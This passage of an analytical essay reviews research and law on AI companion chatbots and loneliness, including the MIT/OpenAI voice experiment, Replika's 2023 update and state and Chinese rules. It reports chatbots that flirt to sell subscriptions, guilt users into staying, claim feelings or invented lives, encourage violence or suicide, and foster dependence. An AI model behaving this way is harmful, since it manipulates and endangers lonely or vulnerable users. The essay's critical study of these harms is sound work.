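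Money may be the greater obstacle. Replika is free to download, but users pay to change the chatbot from a friend to a boyfriend or girlfriend. Guingrich told Science Friday that the chatbot occasionally promotes the paid version and tends to make romantic overtures when a user replies with little more than "yes" or "no". So if the woman is too tired one night to say much, the chatbot may start flirting instead of suggesting that she call a friend or go to bed.

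If a chatbot helps a user make friends, the company may lose a customer. A company that charges a flat monthly fee gains less from each extra hour of use than one that sells advertising, but it still loses the fee when the user no longer needs the app. All Tech Is Human therefore treats time spent and emotional intensity as warning signs when a company uses them to measure success. A better measure would be whether users' relationships with other people improve, but that would be harder to track, and a company would have little financial reason to try.

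### Experiments that change the design

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

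According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers gave the engaging voice written instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express its feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. They instructed the neutral voice to be formal and efficient, whatever the user's emotional state. The text version was ordinary ChatGPT.

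| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use per day (minutes) | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Chatbot messages showing empathy | 47% | 29% | 43% |
| Loneliness, compared with text | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, compared with text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, compared with text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The last three rows are regression coefficients that adjust for how long people used the chatbot and their scores near the start. Negative numbers favour the voice. People in both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent than people who typed, but these differences faded with heavy use. Among people who spent longest with the chatbot, those with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those who used text.

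Fang and colleagues conclude that a more anthropomorphic design doesn't necessarily lead to worse outcomes. This is good evidence against a simple rule that a more humanlike chatbot is always more harmful. It is weaker evidence that an engaging voice is safe, because the analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. People with the engaging voice used it about 40% longer each day than people who typed, and longer use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. Comparing people at equal amounts of use leaves out any harm the voice causes by keeping them talking, which is what critics of engaging design fear most. The association with longer use is also only correlational, since participants chose how long to use the chatbot.

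The text chatbot had no voice, but it produced the most empathetic messages, and people disclosed more about themselves to it. Fang and colleagues suggest that users of a text chatbot are free to imagine whatever voice and personality suits them. If so, a chatbot could sometimes seem just as human to its user, or more so, after a humanlike feature is removed.

The experiment also offers a hint about Guingrich's advice. The text chatbot reminded people of the value of human connection in 23% of its messages and suggested social activities in 15%, more often than either voice version did, but its users didn't end up less lonely. Fang and colleagues didn't vary the encouragement on its own, so it may have helped a little while something else about text made things worse. Still, developers shouldn't assume that telling people to see friends is enough.

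Participants who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less by the end of the study and were more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognised and cared about their negative feelings socialised more. These are correlations, like Guingrich and Graziano's, but they suggest that different ways of seeming human may be linked to opposite outcomes, which a single anthropomorphism score could hide.

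The researchers also randomly gave each person in the voice groups a voice that sounded male or female. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender were lonelier (coefficient 0.17) and more dependent (0.16) at the end. These coefficients were larger than those for either style of voice. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so it needs repeating. If further studies find the same result, developers would have a reason to consider a companion's gender even when its avatar avoids stereotypes.

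Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion app, and participants spent an average of about five minutes a day with ChatGPT. The results may therefore generalize poorly to someone who talks to a Replika girlfriend for an hour every night.

### The case for removing the personality

Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, argues that companies should remove the illusion of personality and thought while researchers work out the risks. Luria, a research fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects to chatbots that pretend to pause for thought, say "Ouch!" or invent a life story. One Meta chatbot told a Facebook group that it had a gifted and disabled child. Luria thinks a companion could still offer emotional support without claiming to have felt the same way. She doesn't think telling users they are talking to a machine is enough, because most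 already know and feel a connection anyway.

Luria's approach has a practical advantage over Guingrich's. A company can stop its chatbot from claiming to miss users without detecting which of them would feel guilty about leaving, and before anyone knows exactly who is at risk. Guingrich's own interviews support removing these messages, and her correlations give no reason to keep them.

The best reply on Guingrich's side is that some of these features may help people who have nowhere else to go, and that a colder chatbot might leave lonely people worse off. Fang and colleagues' neutral voice, which was instructed to restrain its emotions, failed to offer support in 12.6% of messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice. It also more often overlooked a user's distress and didn't suggest that they contact someone.

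That reply is a stronger argument against cold chatbots than against Luria, who wants to keep the support and remove the pretence. Fang and colleagues varied support and pretence together, so their experiment can't show whether a chatbot can be as supportive without the pretence. A useful trial would give two groups equally attentive chatbots, with only one group's chatbot talking about having feelings.

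Removing the personality might also leave much of a chatbot's appeal intact. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, describes people drawn both to humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance, and to qualities no human has, such as constant availability and endless tolerance. A plain chatbot would still have those nonhuman qualities, and someone could come to depend on them without believing the chatbot has a personality.

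Removing features from an existing companion can itself cause harm. In 2023, after Italy imposed sanctions on Replika over children's possible exposure to sexual content, the chatbot's owner, Luka, removed erotic content for everyone. Guingrich and Graziano write that some chatbots then called their users' suggestions gross, and that the change felt like a real break-up to some people. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reported on a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. Luria counts such distress as a reason not to build these attachments in the first place. It is also a reason to make changes gradually and with warning when users are already attached.

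### Harmful traits and planned endings

Other researchers have looked for particular features to change. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, examine four traits in detail: relationships with no natural end, the risk that a company will shut the product down, chatbots that act anxious about being left, and chatbots that make users feel protective. For each trait, they propose possible causes, such as training a chatbot to maximise engagement, and possible harms. They acknowledge that many of these links are speculative and present them as hypotheses to test.

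The first trait shows why "more humanlike" and "less humanlike" are poor instructions. Human relationships change and end, whereas a companion can last as long as its servers do. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the chatbot when the user could no longer talk to it. The problem arises because the chatbot is humanlike in how it appeals for care but very unlike a human in how long it can last.

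Knox and colleagues also have a good answer to Guingrich's question about what people would do without a companion. They compare each chatbot both with no companion and with a more responsibly designed one. A companion that is better for someone than an evening on social media could still be harming them if a better design would have left them with more friends. Being better than no companion is a reason to keep companions available, but it doesn't justify any particular feature.

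Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, propose that designers plan from the start for how a relationship with a companion will end. They studied posts from five Reddit communities about losing a companion or having it change. People who strongly anthropomorphized their companion tended to grieve more intensely, and people who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure. Those who thought a change could be reversed often got stuck trying to fix it. The posts can't show that anthropomorphism caused the grief, because people who post about a loss may be unusually upset, and grief may lead people to describe their companion in more human terms.

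From these findings and from research on grief, Poonsiriwong and colleagues developed four principles:

- A companion should provide a clear ending. Their example is a cloud with few human features and a built-in life cycle that the user knows about from the beginning.
- It should help the user work towards personal goals and practise relationships in the real world.
- It should keep role-play within limits and mark it clearly as fiction.
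- By the end, the user should have learned social skills that last.

For the woman in the new city, this could mean a companion that told her on the first night that it would leave after three months. The company wouldn't need to detect when she was ready for other people, and the ending wouldn't come as a shock. But she might not be ready by then, and she could download a rival app that never ends. The designs are prototypes for discussion, and the principles need testing with users. As a warning, Knox and colleagues point to children in the 1990s who were distressed when their Tamagotchi virtual pets died. They suggest a happier ending, like that of the Tamagotchis that found a partner and moved away.

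In the Stanford report *AI Companions* (September 2026), Hancock, Yang and colleagues take a position close to Guingrich's. They argue that companions should help people practise human connection, not replace it, and they call on companies to resist the incentive to maximise engagement. They treat the overall effect of companions as an open question. The report draws on a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic and that included people from OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster and about when protecting adults becomes paternalism.

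Hancock and colleagues also describe companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". Guingrich told Science Friday that companion apps are built for relationships, whereas ChatGPT is built as a tool, though people can use it for company. If the Stanford report is right, this difference in purpose does little to protect users, and developers of general assistants face the same choices about warmth, memory and talk of feelings as the makers of Replika.

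## Protecting lonely and vulnerable users through design rules and law

Guingrich and Graziano doubt that one rule can suit everyone who uses a companion. In their survey paper, they recommend working out whom these chatbots harm and whom they help, and asking what people would turn to without them. They think particular harms need a response but may not justify banning companions altogether.

One example of serious harm that Guingrich and her colleagues discuss is a man whose Replika encouraged his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He had the motive before he had the chatbot, so they ask whether it magnified that motive. But one of their survey participants wrote that time spent caring for Replika had "probably prevented me from committing suicide twice". Neither story shows how common such outcomes are, but a policymaker who reads only about cases like the first will underestimate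 the harm a ban could do.

### When Replika removed erotic role-play

Guingrich and Graziano's main example of protection going wrong is the 2023 change to Replika. On 3 February that year, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content on the app. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

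Chatbots that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote on Reddit that they were in crisis, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before 1 February switch back. De Freitas and colleagues compared forum posts from before and after the change and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health in the later posts. Forum posts over-represent committed and upset users, but these are good evidence that the change hurt some people badly.

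Guingrich and Graziano conclude that a sanction meant to protect children harmed a different vulnerable group. But Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the removal had nothing to do with Italy's ban and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). The timing makes it plausible that the ban had some influence, but doesn't prove it.

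Even if the order prompted the change, it concerned Italians' data, and the company chose to remove the feature for adults in every country. Italy's authority had cited risks to "emotionally fragile people" as well as minors, so some of the adults who suffered were among those it wanted to protect.

Age checks would have been a narrower remedy. Replika had no age verification until 2 February 2023, although its maker said that it excluded minors, according to the European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*. Italy later fined the company €5 million and found that its newer age checks still fell short. The episode therefore supports effective age checks and gradual changes to companions more than it supports leaving them unregulated.

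It also complicates Guingrich and Graziano's survey, which was under way when the change happened. Anyone who answered in January was rating a different Replika from the one people were using by late February.

### What Guingrich has said about children and crises

Guingrich has said less about children than about adults. The host of Science Friday described reports that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors, and asked her whether any regulations applied. Guingrich replied that advocacy groups were pressing Congress to regulate companions but that policy couldn't keep up with the technology, and she didn't propose an age limit.

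For safeguards in general, Guingrich called for restrictions, appropriate responses and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output so that developers can fix whatever allowed it. Red teaming suits crises well because a tester can pose as a suicidal 14-year-old without putting a child at risk, but it works less well for harm that builds up over months of conversation. When the host mentioned hundreds of complaints about unwanted sexual messages from Replika, Guingrich said the developers would probably call the messages a bug, but that it would be a problem if the company had designed them to sell subscriptions.

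In August 2025, Guingrich and David Ryan Polgar, the founder of All Tech Is Human, wrote *What Are the Most Important Issues with AI Companions?*, an article based on 150 people's answers to a question about the most important issue. Polgar and Guingrich (2025) describe growing concern about children, young adults and vulnerable groups, and warn that highly agreeable chatbots have fed some people's delusions. They note that few regulations deal with companions specifically, but don't draft any. The article's most direct calls for child protection come from respondents, so they aren't necessarily Guingrich's own views.

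Polgar and Guingrich also write that a companion's effect on someone's relationships seems to depend on the person's social needs, their mental health and how humanlike they find the chatbot. Guingrich's trial supports the role of social needs and perceived humanlikeness better than the role of mental health.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Guingrich and Graziano say their trial complicates the worry that vulnerable people are more susceptible, because it found no evidence that they are. They suggest that people's circumstances may matter more than common psychological vulnerabilities. If so, a law aimed at lonely people or those with mental health conditions could protect the wrong group.

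The trial can't settle this, because the vulnerable group was only 31 adults who used Replika for three weeks at the researchers' request. The measure of impact also didn't distinguish harm from benefit, so the two groups would have scored the same even if Replika had hurt the vulnerable participants and helped everyone else by the same amount.

By contrast, an exploratory analysis in the same paper found that people with more mental health difficulties and lower self-esteem anthropomorphised Replika more. However, this result came from a statistical model with 20 predictors selected from 29 candidates using data from only 78 people, which makes chance findings likely, and neither link held in a more conservative model.

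Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford studied many more people for an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and 244 of them also shared their chat histories. The Chinese technology outlet 雷科技 reported in *千万别随便跟AI掏心窝子，斯坦福研究揭露了一个扎心真相* (2026) that frequent chatting was associated with lower well-being among people with few friends, especially those who mainly wanted companionship. But some heavy users who found their chats meaningful had high well-being.

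This supports Guingrich's advice to ask who is using the chatbot, but it counts against her hope that people with few relationships have the most to gain. People with few friends may turn to Character.AI more when they are already miserable, so this doesn't show that it made anyone unhappy.

The study also shows that these users would be hard to identify by asking them. Fewer than 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the platform, yet more than half described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner. In the shared histories, over 80% of conversations involved comfort, personal worries or emotional support.

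A separate team in Singapore studied almost the same question as Guingrich and is more pessimistic. According to the description of their paper in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), companions could deepen social inequality, because people with plenty of friends would use them to practise socialising while isolated people would use them to replace human company. The paper's first author, Zhang Qiyang, wants deliberate safeguards for those who most need human support.

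In an experiment, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-year university students to spend two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting daily with a very supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

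That finding undercuts the claim that companions relieve loneliness, at least over two weeks, but it isn't evidence that they increase it. It is also relevant to Guingrich's question about alternatives. Texting with a stranger worked better than texting with a chatbot, but the researchers had to provide the stranger, and a law that takes away an isolated person's chatbot wouldn't provide anyone to replace it.

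General-purpose assistants may also affect loneliness, even when people use them for work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16). The 14-day group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

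Because 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, this experiment provides little evidence about emotional attachment. Participants wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Asking a colleague to check a letter can lead to a conversation, and a law that covers only companion apps would not restore the conversations lost when people ask a general-purpose AI instead.

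### What the rules require

Most rules on AI companions are newer than Guingrich's main studies. When Polgar and Guingrich wrote their article, five US states had proposed or passed bills that mentioned companions. They also noted that the European Union's AI Act doesn't name companion chatbots and that it was unclear whether the act's "high risk" category covers them.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referring users to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. During long sessions, they must remind these users every three hours that the chatbot isn't human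 and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

The crisis protocol is the best-supported of these requirements. It responds to what a user says, so it doesn't depend on knowing in advance who is vulnerable. A good protocol would keep the chatbot talking while it directs the user to help. The survey participant who credited Replika with preventing two suicide attempts might have fared worse if the chatbot had ended the conversation.

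The evidence for reminders is weaker. Guingrich told Science Friday that people form relationships with chatbots even when they know and say that they are talking to a machine. The three-hour interval is also so long that a teenager who talked to a companion for an hour every night would never see the reminder. Neither would someone who used Replika for about ten minutes a day, as the trial's participants were asked to do.

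New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. It extends the three-hourly reminders to adults. This makes sense because little is known about which users are at risk, but the reminders have the same weakness.

China's 2026 rules address emotional dependence more directly. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, companies would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when someone talks explicitly about suicide, and a guardian's consent before a minor uses AI for emotional companionship. Companion services would have to make it easy to leave a conversation.

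Guingrich's interviews support that last requirement, because some of her participants felt guilty about leaving when Replika said it missed them. The duty to detect dependence is harder to carry out. Someone may talk to a chatbot every day because they depend on it or because they enjoy it, and the Stanford study suggests that people's stated reasons are a poor guide. A company would have to analyse users' private conversations to find out more, so a rule meant to protect vulnerable people could also put them under closer surveillance.

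The US Federal Trade Commission has so far demanded information from seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI. In September 2025, it ordered them to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement, and to provide information about age restrictions and the use of personal information from conversations.

Companies' answers to these orders could fill the biggest gap in the research, though the orders don't tell them how to design a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano studied 78 people who chatted with Replika, and the Stanford team had chat histories from 244 volunteers. Companies have records of millions of conversations, including those with minors and with people who stopped using the app, two groups that academic studies rarely reach.

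### What All Tech Is Human recommends

All Tech Is Human's 2026 recommendations go further than the US state laws. Polgar and Leah Ferentinos were the lead authors and Guingrich was one of many contributors and reviewers, so the recommendations are best read as the organisation's position. All Tech Is Human wants standards that stop companions from presenting themselves as irreplaceable, for instance by telling a user "I'm the only one who understands you." It also wants the law to prohibit emotional manipulation meant to increase engagement or sales.

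It also recommends that companies collect as little intimate data as possible, keep it only briefly and let people refuse secondary uses without losing access to the service. Policymakers would clarify whether the developer or the platform is responsible when a companion causes harm, and independent auditors would check the products.

The rule against claims of exclusivity is practical because a tester can check for such claims without diagnosing anyone. The privacy proposals are harder to combine with All Tech Is Human's call for companions to adapt when users show grief, crisis or obsessive use. A chatbot can react to one alarming message without storing it, but it needs some record to notice that someone has been withdrawing from friends for two months. Processing data on the user's own device, which the organisation favours where possible, would ease this conflict.

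Detection can also fail when people describe danger in words that developers don't expect. One survey respondent, a specialist in gender-based violence, gave the example of a woman in South Sudan who says "my husband is teaching me lessons." A chatbot trained mostly on clinical English might not recognise this as abuse. All Tech Is Human therefore advises against designing for one universal user and recommends testing with marginalised groups.

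The recommendations draw on what the organisation calls a non-scientific survey of 108 people in its own community. Of these, 45.4% expected companions to have a net negative effect on society over the next ten years, and 13.9% expected a net positive one. Only 19.8% thought companions could reduce loneliness. The answers reflect the worries of people interested in responsible technology and aren't evidence of which safeguards work.

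### The case for bans and recalls

Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on media and technology, thinks nobody under 18 should use AI companions. In Senate testimony for the group, Torney (2025) argued that constant affirmation works especially well on teenagers because their developing brains seek social validation and peer acceptance. The group's polling found that 72% of US teenagers had used a companion and 52% used one regularly. These figures show how many teenagers a ban would affect, but they don't measure how many had been harmed.

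The law professor Gaia Bernstein wants governments to treat AI companions as a public health problem. At a Brookings (2026) event, she described several levels of harm, starting with chatbots that lack guardrails and convince users to kill themselves, followed by addictive features. On this view, a companion is like a dangerous consumer product, which regulators can recall without first identifying the customers most at risk.

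Guingrich's case against a blanket ban is strongest for adults. Her examples are people with social anxiety, trauma or unhealthy relationships, who may have no better option. Neither of her main studies included children, so her finding of no overall harm over three weeks doesn't refute Common Sense Media's position. Her question about alternatives also has a different answer for most teenagers, who see other young people at school. An age limit would only delay their access to companions, and would leave adults free to choose.

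The harm from a ban on companion apps for minors would fall mainly on isolated teenagers, such as those whose families are the source of the problem. An age limit also depends on reliable age checks, and Italy found Replika's deficient even after two years of scrutiny. Teenagers shut out of companion apps could still confide in a general assistant, so California's crisis protocols and All Tech Is Human's limits on manipulation would remain useful alongside a ban.

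A recall would affect people who are already attached to their chatbots. On Science Friday, the journalist David Adam described users' grief when a romantic companion app called Soulmate closed down. They said they knew the chatbots weren't real, but that their own feelings were. A regulator could reduce the shock by stopping new sign-ups first and giving existing users months of notice. But if a chatbot is encouraging people to kill themselves, the danger of leaving it running outweighs the grief of losing it.
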